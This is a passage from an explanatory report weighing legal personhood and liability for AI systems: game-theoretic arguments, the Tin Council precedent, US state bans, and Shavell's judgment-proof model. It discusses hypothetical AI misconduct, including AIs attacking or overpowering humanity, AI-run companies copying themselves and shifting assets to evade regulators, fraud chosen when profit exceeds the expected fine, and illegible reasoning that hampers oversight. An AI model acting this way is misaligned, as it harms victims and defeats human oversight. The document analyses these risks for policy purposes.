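Salib and Goldstein would instead give these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, whoever performs first risks getting nothing back, so the two sides make no deal and each keeps something worth 1. If courts enforce the deal, each side ends up with something worth 3.

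The other rights protect the gains from the deal. Without property rights, the AI's owner could take back the computing time. Without the right to sue for harm, a customer could threaten to destroy the AI unless it worked for less. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a contract not to go to war would be useless because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

Each trade gains a side 3, while winning a war gains it 5,000. But a side can win a war only once, and the war ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. As long as neither side knows which trade will be the last, both can do better by continuing to trade.

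This arithmetic leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but with their numbers that is true only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per trade. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance, at every trade, that humans will repeal the AI's rights would have much the same effect. The result therefore depends on how fast trade creates wealth and how long each side trusts the arrangement to last.

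Even with these rights, both sides might still attack. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking too, because it then gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and argue that a law granting rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate. In their model, rights make peace possible, but whether it happens depends on each side trusting the other not to attack.

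Humans must also have something to sell. They might, even to an AI that is better than them at everything. If checking the cables in a data centre would take an AI an hour that it could spend on research worth £1,000, the AI gains by paying a technician £50 to do it, even if the technician takes three times as long. This works only while the AI's time is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could end if humans had no useful work to offer, or if keeping them alive used up energy that the AI wanted more than their labour.

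Their evidence that trade prevents violence comes from humans. They cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of studies on trade between countries found about twice as many linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is reasonable support for a general tendency, but a good deal of research linked trade with conflict, and AI systems, unlike human trading partners, may be able to copy themselves or improve their own minds.

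### What the AI system would be liable for

In this theory, an AI must have rights before it can be held liable, because a court cannot threaten to take anything from an AI with no property and no future. Salib and Goldstein argue that once an AI can earn and spend money, courts can fine it or ban it from some kinds of business, as they would a dishonest lawyer. Courts can also match the penalty to the offence, which is impossible when the only penalty is deletion.

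The duties they suggest are mostly about power. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. It could also make them keep records of how they use computing power and share copies of themselves with regulators. The penalty would depend on how much closer the offence brought the AI to being uncontrollable, because such an offence may not have hurt anyone yet.

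Accident victims need compensation. A cyclist with £80,000 of medical bills needs £80,000, however little power the AI gained by hitting her. Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems could lose money through liability as humans do, so she would have a claim. But an AI with only £5,000 in savings would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay what it owed her. Their argument that assets create an incentive is sound, but the size of the incentive depends on how much the AI owns and on whether real AI systems respond to losing money at all, which researchers can test.

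### Would assets make AI systems more dangerous?

Owning property would give an AI power, because it could spend money on computing time to make itself more capable, or on weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein's answer to this worry depends on how powerful the AI already is. They argue that rights make no difference if the AI is strong enough to defeat humanity without them, or weak enough to stay under control even with them. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack, so granting it rights can't make conflict more likely and at worst delays it.

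Salib and Goldstein concede that delay could be harmful. An AI might use its earnings to grow until it no longer fears a war or gains anything from trade, and then win a war it might have lost earlier. The duties on self-improvement are meant to prevent this. They also suggest investing in defences, such as an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, which might hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

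Their answer depends heavily on assuming that, without rights, conflict is nearly certain. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Using the hardest case is a good way to test whether a remedy is strong enough, but it makes the remedy's safety hard to judge, because almost any change looks harmless if disaster is coming anyway. If developers could usually contain a moderately powerful AI, or if such an AI would usually cooperate without being paid, giving it money could increase the danger.

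The claim about low-power systems has a similar weakness. Salib and Goldstein say that if a little extra money would make a system a serious threat, it was probably not a low-power system in the first place. That makes the claim nearly true by definition, and it doesn't help a legislature decide whether a given system is low-power.

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, because they expect it to be hard to tell when moderately powerful systems are about to arrive. They think an early grant would do little harm, since a low-power AI can't threaten humanity. But a low-power AI can still injure a cyclist, and if the law made it liable instead of its deployer, she would have to collect damages from a system that had only just started to earn money.

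## The case for keeping responsibility with people and existing companies

Today, a cyclist hit by a delivery robot can bring a claim against the company that deployed it. Opponents of AI personhood want to keep it that way because they expect that an AI system with legal personhood would take on the duties while somebody else kept the money.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this case in 2017, after the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons. They accepted that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, but thought it should do so only if that helps the people the law already protects. They expected electronic persons to harm those people in two ways.

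A company could deliberately use AI personhood to avoid liability. For example, a courier firm could send robots that are legal persons on its riskiest routes and keep the fees while the robots took on the liability. Courts can sometimes disregard a legal person and hold the people or companies behind it responsible, but they rarely do, and they need a legal basis to do so.

Legal personhood for robots could leave victims without a remedy even if nobody set out to avoid responsibility. If no human directs a robot any more, a court has no human to hold responsible. A statute could require manufacturers to put money into an account for each robot, but the account could later be emptied. When a human wrongdoer can't pay, the law can impose other penalties, including prison, but these would have little effect on a robot. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared a "legal black hole" in which people's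 responsibilities would disappear and nobody could be held accountable.

They thought lawmakers might, with very careful planning, find ways to hold robots to their duties. But they saw little to gain from trying, since nobody has to build machines that deserve rights. They cited the US Department of Defense's manual on the law of war, which places duties on the person who uses an autonomous weapon, not on the weapon itself.

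### The collapse of the International Tin Council

Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, a London-based organisation of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable. By 1985 its members were the United Kingdom, 22 other states and the European Economic Community. English law gave the Council the legal capacities of a company, so it could buy tin and borrow money in its own name.

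The Council's manager bought tin when the price fell, meaning to sell it when the price recovered. In the early 1980s it did not recover, and he kept buying, largely on credit. On 24 October 1985 he told the London Metal Exchange that the Council could no longer meet its commitments. The exchange stopped trading tin, the price collapsed, and the Council owed banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors tried several ways to get paid:

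1. **Suing the Council.** It was immune from most lawsuits, though not from the enforcement of arbitration awards. One broker, Maclaine Watson, won an award of about £6 million and still could not collect it.
2. **Winding it up.** The courts refused to liquidate the Council like a bankrupt company, because they did not think Parliament had meant company law to apply to an organisation of states.
3. **Suing the members.** In 1989 the House of Lords held that the creditors had made their contracts with the Council and with nobody else. The judges found no rule of English or international law that made the member states pay its debts.

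Diplomacy was the only remaining option. In 1990 the members settled the claims for £182.5 million, a fraction of the total, without admitting liability.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant blame the novelty of the Council, which left the judges with no precedent to follow. They contrast the judges' decision with that of a British-American tribunal in the 1920s, which heard a claim involving the Cayuga, a tribe that was a corporation under New York law but not under international law. That tribunal looked past the corporation to its individual members. But a treaty required it to apply principles of fairness, and the House of Lords was under no such requirement.

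The Tin Council is good evidence that creating a new legal person can leave creditors unable to collect from its very rich backers when the statute doesn't specify who is liable for its debts. It is weaker evidence against a statute that makes the backers liable. Parliament could have made the members guarantee the Council's debts, and a legislature could make deployers guarantee the debts of their AI systems. But the precedent also understates the danger, because the Council's creditors were professionals who chose to deal with it and could have asked for a guarantee. A cyclist hit by a robot can't ask for one beforehand, and the robot's owner has less reason than a government to pay for the sake of its reputation.

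The three also worried about legal persons that have plenty of money but that nobody can sue. Their example is the United Nations. In 2016 an American appeals court held that the UN was immune from claims by Haitians over a cholera epidemic that its peacekeepers had brought to the country.

### The open letter of 2018

The experts who wrote to the European Commission in April 2018 objected to electronic persons on technical, ethical and legal grounds. They thought Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction, and had wrongly assumed that nobody could be held responsible for what a self-learning machine does. They also wrote that legal personality for a robot "is inappropriate whatever the legal status model", a line quoted in *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood. They considered three models:

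- If the model is a human being, the robot would acquire rights to dignity or pay, which would conflict with human rights.
- If the model is a company, the robot would need humans behind it to represent and direct it.
- If the model is a trust, it would need a human trustee, so the robot's status would not remove the need for a responsible person.

The technical objection is weaker now. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose personhood as firmly as the signatories did, wrote in November 2026 that AI systems can negotiate agreements, make financial transactions and commit felonies by hacking on their own. The point that companies have humans behind them also looks less secure, now that some lawyers think existing statutes permit a company with no members. But it still works well as a recommendation, because if companies are acceptable because humans stand behind them, a legislature can require that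 humans continue to do so.

### Companies with nobody to imprison

Later critics have focused on companies. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) argue that robot rights resemble corporate rights more than human rights. They contend that corporate rights have mainly helped capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters, and that robot rights could shield the AI industry from legal accountability.

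Hoel and Aguirre think an AI system could get most of a company's rights by running the company, without any law on AI personhood. Companies can own property, sue, and spend money on elections, and Hoel (2026) writes in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that an AI that runs a company "inherits all those rights too". The rights still belong to the company, just as a chief executive does not acquire her employer's right to sue. But a chief executive answers to a board and to shareholders. In a company with neither, the software making the decisions could use those rights freely, which is close to what Hoel fears.

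The worry extends beyond Argentina to Delaware, where many American companies are registered. A draft bill there that would let AI agents manage companies has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*.

Markovic also describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre's paper in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges and moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and newly created ones. Human fraudsters already do this, but they need time and accomplices, whereas software can copy itself.

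Hoel and Aguirre add that such a company would break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine. Suppose a fraud would earn £2 million and carries a 10 per cent chance of a £5 million fine. The expected fine is £500,000, so a company that cares only about money commits the fraud. A human director facing a 10 per cent chance of three years in prison might well refuse. Raising the fine to £30 million would make the expected fine larger than the profit, but only for a company that has £30 million to lose. Ordinary companies do differ from such a company, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because directors seldom go to prison for what their companies do.

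Prosecutors would also struggle to prove intent, which many corporate crimes require. In an AI-run company, the evidence would lie in records of the software's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre would not let a company register or do business in a state unless a known person really controlled it and answered for its conduct. They want a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and more liability for developers who build opaque agents. They also suggest that the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, could help cut off bank access for companies without a responsible human.

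They admit that they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the accountable human. The history of companies suggests this is a serious gap. In the 1990s the few hundred inhabitants of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 company directorships between them, mostly for businesses they knew nothing about. Requiring the accountable person to have real control is better than requiring only a name, but somebody has to check that the person has that control.

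The proposal does more to deter harm than to compensate victims, because even an honest supervisor may not have much money. If she earns £40,000 a year and the company's robots do £5 million of damage, her responsibility gives her a strong reason to be careful, but she can pay the victims almost nothing.

Hoel's broadest objection is that rights exist to free their holders from control, so any AI rights mean some loss of human control. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that American law could let humans switch off even an AI system with fundamental rights. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety. They argue that permanent deletion might be hard to justify, but that a reversible shutdown that keeps a copy of the system would be lawful in almost every case that matters for safety. This is a decent answer on safety, but it doesn't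 help anyone the system has already injured, because a system that is switched off earns no money to pay them.

### The states that forbid AI personhood

Several American states have decided to settle the matter by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which had become law by September 2026. These are the main ones:

| State | Status | Content |
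|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A definition of "person" for reading the state's statutes |
| Utah | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 | No government body may grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and a list of other things |
| Tennessee | Law by September 2026 | Bars AI personhood |
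| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; not law by September | Bars AI personhood |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | Pending in June 2026 | Bars personhood, marriage, property and corporate office for AI; declares AI not conscious |
| Missouri | Pending in June 2026 | Similar to Ohio's |

Sources disagree about whether North Dakota's law bans AI personhood. Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) and AI Frontiers both call it a ban, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) points out that legislators removed the prohibition before they passed the bill. The original text would also have denied personhood to corporations, a much bigger change than denying it to AI.

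The sponsors of the early laws were mostly reacting to campaigns for the rights of animals and rivers, and the laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, and the list in Washington's bill includes weather.

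The newer bills focus more on liability. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wants to prevent companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio's bill is the most detailed about who would be responsible instead. An AI could not own anything, so whatever it manages would belong to the people or organisations behind it. The owner or user would be responsible for harm, and developers would be responsible for defective products. The ban on corporate office would also stop a company from formally naming an AI as a director, though a human director could still do whatever the software recommends.

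The enacted laws change little for now, because no AI system had rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. A legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it complains that the laws close the question permanently. But the suggested remedy, a ten-year expiry date, is sensible because it would keep the ban in place today and force legislators to look at it again.

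### What a ban leaves open

A ban on AI personhood doesn't help people harmed by the ownerless agents that Leibo and colleagues describe, because it prevents them from suing the agent when there is nobody else to sue.

Opponents of personhood rightly reply that courts can seize assets without making anything a person. American prosecutors already bring forfeiture cases against cash, and this doesn't make the cash a legal person. A legislature could let victims claim against an ownerless agent's account in the same way, but it should say so expressly. Idaho's one-sentence ban leaves it unclear whether a status limited to holding a fund and defending claims would count as "personhood".

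Ordinary shell companies are a bigger loophole. An owner who wants to avoid paying for a robot's accidents doesn't need the robot to be a legal person. She can put it into a limited company with £5,000 in the bank, in Idaho as easily as anywhere else. Hoel and Aguirre recognise this, so they ask for more than a ban. AI Frontiers notes that the exclusion laws don't address whether software may run a company, and suggests that companies run by software could show how AI agents respond to legal incentives.

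Companies can contest responsibility without AI personhood. When a mother sued Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with its chatbot, the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that product liability law did not apply because it offered a service, not a product. A federal judge accepted neither argument in May 2025, as Schneier (2026) recounts in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. Neither a ban on AI personhood nor a law like California's, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, would have affected these arguments.

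AI Frontiers' main objection is that a ban rules out a legal tool before anyone knows whether it works. A state could test a narrow legal status on a small scale to see whether the threat of losing money makes AI agents behave better. AI Frontiers would prefer specific prohibitions, such as barring AI systems from voting or holding bank accounts. But an AI without a bank account would find it hard to pay damages, so that prohibition would undermine the experiment.

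AI Frontiers also warns that laws are hard to undo. Personhood would be harder to undo than a ban. Idaho could repeal its ban without anyone losing property, but a state that granted AI systems personhood and later revoked it would have to decide what happens to their money, their contracts and the claims against them. Some of those systems may also be very good at arguing to keep their legal status.

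## Would an AI entity be able to pay?

Milei says that an AI-run company would have a net worth for its victims to claim against. Chesterman worries about a self-driving car that is a legal person and owns nothing. Both situations are possible, because legal personhood allows an entity to own property but doesn't give it any. A robot with £20 million could pay more compensation than most people could. So the disagreement is about how much AI entities would own, how much harm they could do, and how they would behave if the harm could exceed their assets.

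Nobody has good figures yet, but an AI entity could probably operate with few assets. A steelworks needs land and furnaces, which a court can sell to pay damages, but a company that sells AI-written financial advice can rent its computing by the hour, and its owners can take out the profits every year. A memberless company has no owners to withdraw its profits, so they might build up and be available to pay damages. But whoever sets it up could sign a contract that sends most of its income to a developer as licence fees.

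### How a lack of assets weakens care

The usual starting point is a model by Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked what happens to a party's behaviour when it could do more damage than it can pay for. Under strict liability, the model works like this:

1. The party chooses how much to spend on care. Call this *x*. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra pound helps less than the one before. Call the probability of an accident *p(x)*.
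2. If an accident happens, it does a fixed amount of harm, *H*.
3. A court orders the party to pay *H*. The party's assets, *A*, are smaller than *H*, so it pays *A* and the victims bear the rest.

The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)H*. The party instead minimises *x + p(x)A*, because it can never lose more than its assets, *A*. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability.

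For society's benefit, a party should keep spending on care until another £1 prevents only £1 of expected harm. But if its assets are a tenth of the harm, it stops when another £1 would still prevent £10 of expected harm, because it would have to pay only £1 of that £10. Shavell proves that a party with few enough assets takes no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

### A worked example

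Suppose an AI entity runs a fleet of delivery robots that could cause a fire costing £10 million. The chance of a fire is 2 per cent a year. Better batteries and inspections would cost £60,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent.

These precautions cost £60,000 and reduce expected harm from £200,000 a year to £100,000, so the entity ought to take them.

Now suppose the entity has £1 million and faces strict liability. It expects to lose 2 per cent of that, or £20,000, a year without the precautions and £10,000 with them. Spending £60,000 on precautions would save it only £10,000, so it doesn't take them. They are worth the cost only if 1 per cent of the entity's assets is at least £60,000, which means it must have at least £6 million.

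Under negligence, the precaution is financially worthwhile for an entity with at least £3 million. A court that knows the facts would find it negligent to skip a £60,000 precaution that prevents £100,000 of harm. An entity that skips it faces the same 2 per cent chance of losing everything as under strict liability, but one that takes it isn't liable even if there is a fire. The precaution therefore removes the whole 2 per cent risk of having to pay, whereas under strict liability it removes only half.

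In general, if care costs *c* and cuts the probability of an accident from *p₀* to *p₁*, the entity takes care under strict liability when *(p₀ − p₁)A* is at least *c*, and under negligence when *p₀A* is at least *c*. The table applies these conditions to entities of three sizes.

| Entity's assets | Rule | Takes care? | Chance of fire each year | Victims get after a £10 million fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
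| £1 million | Strict liability | No | 2% | £1 million |
| £1 million | Negligence | No | 2% | £1 million |
| £4 million | Strict liability | No | 2% | £4 million |
| £4 million | Negligence | Yes | 1% | Nothing |
| £8 million | Strict liability | Yes | 1% | £8 million |
| £8 million | Negligence | Yes | 1% | Nothing |

The £4 million entity is the odd case, because the neighbours as a group are better off under negligence even though it leaves the victims of a fire with nothing. Fires are rarer under negligence, so the neighbours expect to bear £100,000 of losses a year. Under strict liability they would expect £200,000 of losses and only £80,000 in compensation, so they would bear £120,000 themselves.

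This advantage depends on courts being able to tell whether the entity took reasonable care. That is already hard with batteries, and it would be harder if the precaution were another month of software testing. The Law Commission already doubts that courts have a good standard of care for machines.

The size of the harm, *H*, doesn't appear in either formula, so once the harm exceeds the entity's assets, a larger harm gives the entity no further reason to be careful under strict liability. If a fire would cost £10 billion instead of £10 million, the same precautions would be worth £100 million a year to society, but the entity with £1 million in assets would still refuse to spend £60,000 on them.

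Limited assets weaken the incentive to make accidents smaller even more than the incentive to prevent them. Shavell's model does not cover precautions that reduce the size of the harm, because it treats the harm as fixed, but the same logic applies. Suppose a sprinkler system would reduce the damage from a fire from £10 million to £5 million. Under strict liability, an entity with £1 million would lose all of it either way, so the sprinklers would save it nothing. Spending limits and automatic shutdowns often limit the damage from AI agents in a similar way. An entity with few assets would have little financial reason to install them if the reduced loss would still exceed what it owns.

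Shavell also assumes that care takes effort but not money. If the entity has to buy its precautions, strict liability works slightly better, because after a fire victims could have taken the money it spent on batteries anyway. In the delivery example, the threshold drops from £6 million to £5.94 million. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care costs money, strict liability can lead to more care than negligence. Negligence still has the lower threshold in the delivery example, but Shavell's ranking of the two rules doesn't always hold.

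### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

The entity also has to decide whether to run the robots at all. Even with the precautions, the fleet costs society £160,000 a year, made up of £100,000 in expected harm and £60,000 for care. If the fleet earns less than that after its other expenses, it should not run. But under strict liability, the entity with £1 million expects to pay only £20,000 a year in damages, so it will run the fleet whenever its profit before damages is more than £20,000. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

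A negligence rule does not help here, because an entity that has taken reasonable care is not liable for the £100,000 of harm that its robots will still do on average, and so can ignore it. This weakness of negligence applies to rich companies too, though Shavell notes that a lack of assets makes it worse.

Insurance could solve much of this, but the parties that most need it have the least reason to buy it. A fair premium for £10 million of cover would be £100,000 a year for a careful entity. If the entity has only £1 million, nine-tenths of that premium covers damage it would never have to pay for if it were uninsured. Insurance and precautions together would cost it £160,000 a year, while with neither it would lose an average of £20,000 a year.

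Some people would insure anyway because they fear losing everything. In Shavell's model, such a party buys full cover once its assets pass a certain level, provided that the insurer can observe how careful it is. A party that cares only about its average return never buys cover voluntarily if its assets are smaller than the harm. Many AI-run companies are more like this second party. Milei's ideal investor spreads her money over dozens of them and loses little when one fails. Software told to maximise expected profit would presumably also consider only the average return.

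Insurance also changes how much care a party takes. If the insurer can check the batteries and charges less for good ones, the entity buys them. If the insurer can't check, the entity has paid its premium and has little left to lose. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds the same pattern when the law makes insurance compulsory.

The model leaves out the future profits a company loses when it goes bankrupt. A company with £1 million in the bank and a loyal customer base may have much more than £1 million to lose, even though victims can't collect the value of its customer base. This should make established AI-run companies more careful than the example suggests. The effect is weaker for a new company, or for one whose owner could quickly start again with the same software.

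### What American factories did after 1998

The best evidence that protection from liability changes behaviour comes from industrial pollution. Such evidence is needed because managers might follow safety rules for other reasons, such as habit, decency or worry about bad publicity.

The US Superfund law makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up, even after the sites have closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, which can bankrupt the company that ran the site. If that company was a subsidiary, the government will want to collect from its parent.

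Until 1998, whether a parent company had to pay for its subsidiary's pollution depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in seven regions made a parent pay as an "operator" if it controlled the subsidiary or, in some of those regions, merely had the power to. In the other four, the parent paid only if there were grounds for veil piercing, such as fraud. Then the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself, and that ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, isn't enough. The ruling gave parents in the seven regions much better protection, which parents in the other four already had.

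In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this as a natural experiment. They compared how pollution changed at plants in the two groups of regions, using figures that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2003. The sample covers 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main estimates compare plants with the same parent and allow for national trends in each chemical, so the result should not be affected by a general decline in the use of some solvent or by a parent that became careless everywhere.

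After the ruling, plants in the seven regions released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. The increase was about 17 per cent for subsidiaries of publicly listed companies. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants without a parent company, as one would expect if the ruling caused the increase, since those plants gained nothing from it. The result also held when they left out each region in turn.

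The plants' output and employment hardly changed, but they became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to report waste-reducing improvements to their production processes, such as modified equipment. Cheaper measures, such as better record keeping and maintenance schedules, continued as before. So the evidence supports Shavell's prediction about care but not his prediction about activity. Akey and Appel argue that output hardly changed because preventing ground pollution mostly takes large one-off investments, which don't affect how much it is worth producing afterwards.

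Two other results fit the theory. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their bills, and so were more likely to leave a clean-up unpaid. The share of subsidiaries with a high-risk credit score also rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3 per cent. Parent companies may have left less money in their subsidiaries once they no longer had to cover their clean-up costs, though the extra clean-up risk could also explain the rise.

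An increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, and pounds of waste are only a rough measure of harm. But the legal change was also modest, because subsidiaries still had to pay for clean-ups out of their own assets and separate rules on waste disposal still applied to every working plant. Moving liability from a rich deployer to an AI entity with almost no assets would be a much bigger change, particularly in a country that has promised not to regulate AI.

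In 2008 the *Apex Oil* decision made it harder for companies to escape some clean-up duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders then charged the affected companies more, and the affected companies that were near bankruptcy polluted less. This suggests that lenders can make a company behave when their own money is at risk. An AI entity that rents everything and owes nothing would have no lenders to make it behave.

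### Evidence that limited liability changes little

California is the best counterexample. Until its reforms of 1929 and 1931, it made shareholders personally liable for their companies' debts in proportion to their shares. Someone with 1 per cent of the shares owed 1 per cent of every debt, with no upper limit. From August 1929 a company could give its shareholders limited liability by ending its name with "Limited" or "Ltd.", much as an Argentine company would have to call itself "Automated". In 1931 a new code extended limited liability to California's companies in general (Weinstein 2000, *Limited Liability in California*).

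If limited liability were as valuable as Milei thinks, share prices should have risen when California adopted it. Weinstein (2003), in *Share Price Changes and the Arrival of Limited Liability in California*, found no sign that they did, and at best weak evidence that people formed more companies. The committee of lawyers that drafted the new code had argued that the old rule discouraged outside investment, which is close to Milei's argument. Weinstein (2005), in *Limited Liability in California 1928–31: It's the Lawyers*, concluded that it was lawyers who had wanted the change.

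A simple explanation for the flat share prices is that a bank charges a company more interest when it can't collect from shareholders, so shareholders pay for their protection through higher borrowing costs. California's old rule was also fairly mild, because shareholders were liable for only three years after the company took on a debt, and creditors could agree to waive the claim.

This evidence has little bearing on accidents. A cyclist run over by a limited company had no chance to charge it more beforehand for the risk of not being paid in full. Huge accident claims were also almost unknown at the time. Weinstein searched for class actions by accident victims against Californian companies between 1900 and 1928 and found none. Share prices also don't measure how carefully the companies behaved. The Californian evidence is stronger against the claim that investors need limited liability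 than against the claim that limited liability harms victims.

Large companies can also operate without limited liability. American Express had the same kind of shareholder liability until 1965, and investors willingly traded its shares. In 1991 two law professors, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposed something like California's old rule for accident claims alone. Their proposal would greatly increase what the victims of an AI-run company could collect, but only if the company had shareholders.

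Another reason for doubt is that managers often have more to lose than shareholders. A manager whose company goes bankrupt may lose their only job, while a shareholder with fifty investments can absorb the loss. Weinstein notes that managers' caution may offset the temptation to gamble. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2010) found that companies facing the risk of large liabilities tried to reduce the danger by growing, and that a company's response was related to its managers' shareholdings. Akey and Appel cite this work as evidence against the idea that companies in trouble gamble with other people's money.

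This is fairly reassuring about ordinary companies but much less so about AI-run ones. If companies with few assets behave better than Shavell's model predicts partly because their managers are nervous, a company without managers should behave more as the model predicts. The Bestfoods study offers weak evidence for this, because the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives had pay packages that rewarded risk.

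Liability may also fail to deter defendants who are rich enough to pay. Akey and Appel mention work by Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales, who argue that companies are well aware of their legal liability for pollution but aren't necessarily deterred by it. A company may expect the claims to arrive decades later, or not at all. In that case, moving liability to an AI entity would reduce deterrence less than the model suggests, because liability was a weaker deterrent to begin with, but victims would still lose their compensation.

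### How much worse than today's developers?

No defendant is certain to be able to pay for the largest harms, though critics of AI personhood sometimes write as if holding people or companies liable would guarantee payment. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Insurance has already failed to cover all of a smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

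Still, a leading developer can pay for a great deal. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table compares Anthropic with an AI entity that has $1 million, assuming neither has insurance.

| Harm | Share the AI entity could pay | Share the developer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | All | All |
| $50 million | 2% | All |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | All |
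| $1 trillion | 0.0001% | 13% |

The developer's column is only a rough guide. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so in a bankruptcy its victims might have to share its assets with some very large suppliers. But its shareholders would lose the value of the whole business as well as the cash, which gives them more reason to avoid a disaster than the cash alone would.

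For small harms, it makes little difference whether the developer or the AI entity is liable, because either could pay for a $100,000 car accident. The difference is greatest for harms between about $1 million and $100 billion, which include most industrial accidents, large frauds and serious failures in hospitals. The developer can pay for these in full, while the entity can pay little.

Neither the developer nor the AI entity could pay in full for a $1 trillion disaster, but in Shavell's model it still matters which of them is liable, because the one with more to lose would spend more on prevention. Suppose a precaution would reduce the chance of the disaster by one percentage point, which would be worth $10 billion to society. Under strict liability, a developer with $131 billion to lose would spend up to $1.31 billion on it, which is far too little, but an AI entity with $1 million would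 spend only up to $10,000.

Most victims today, however, have a claim against whoever used the AI system, which may be a delivery firm with a few vans, rather than against a company like Anthropic. An AI entity with £1 million would be no worse a defendant than a human-run firm with the same amount. The cost of personhood to victims therefore depends on whom the AI entity replaces.

If an AI entity replaces a richer defendant, the loss to victims can be large. Suppose the delivery robots from the worked example belong to a firm with £8 million, which faces strict liability and therefore takes care. Expected harm is £100,000 a year and expected compensation is £80,000, so the neighbours bear £20,000. Now suppose the law makes an AI entity with £1 million liable instead of the firm, and the entity drops the precautions. Expected harm doubles to £200,000, expected compensation falls to £20,000,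 and the neighbours bear £180,000 a year, nine times as much. More than half of the increase comes from extra fires and the rest from lost compensation.

If the firm stays liable alongside the entity, the neighbours are no worse off, because the firm still has £8 million to lose and still buys the better batteries. If there is nobody else to hold liable, as when an agent's owner has vanished, the neighbours get £1 million from the entity after a fire instead of nothing.

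### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the accounts of AI-run companies after a few years of trading, matched with the court awards against them. If awards rarely exceed a company's assets and insurance, inability to pay is a problem only in disasters, where developers already have the same problem. If a large share of awards goes unpaid, while victims of similar accidents involving ordinary companies do collect, the critics are right about compensation. Wyoming could start collecting this evidence now from the DAOs it has registered since 2021.

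Researchers would need a natural experiment like Bestfoods to test whether AI entities with few assets also take less care. For example, one state might let AI entities replace deployers as defendants while a neighbouring state does not, and the same model of delivery robot might operate in both. If accidents per mile then rose in the first state, mainly among entities with little money, that would be strong evidence that Shavell's model applies to AI entities.

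## Many small entities running the same model

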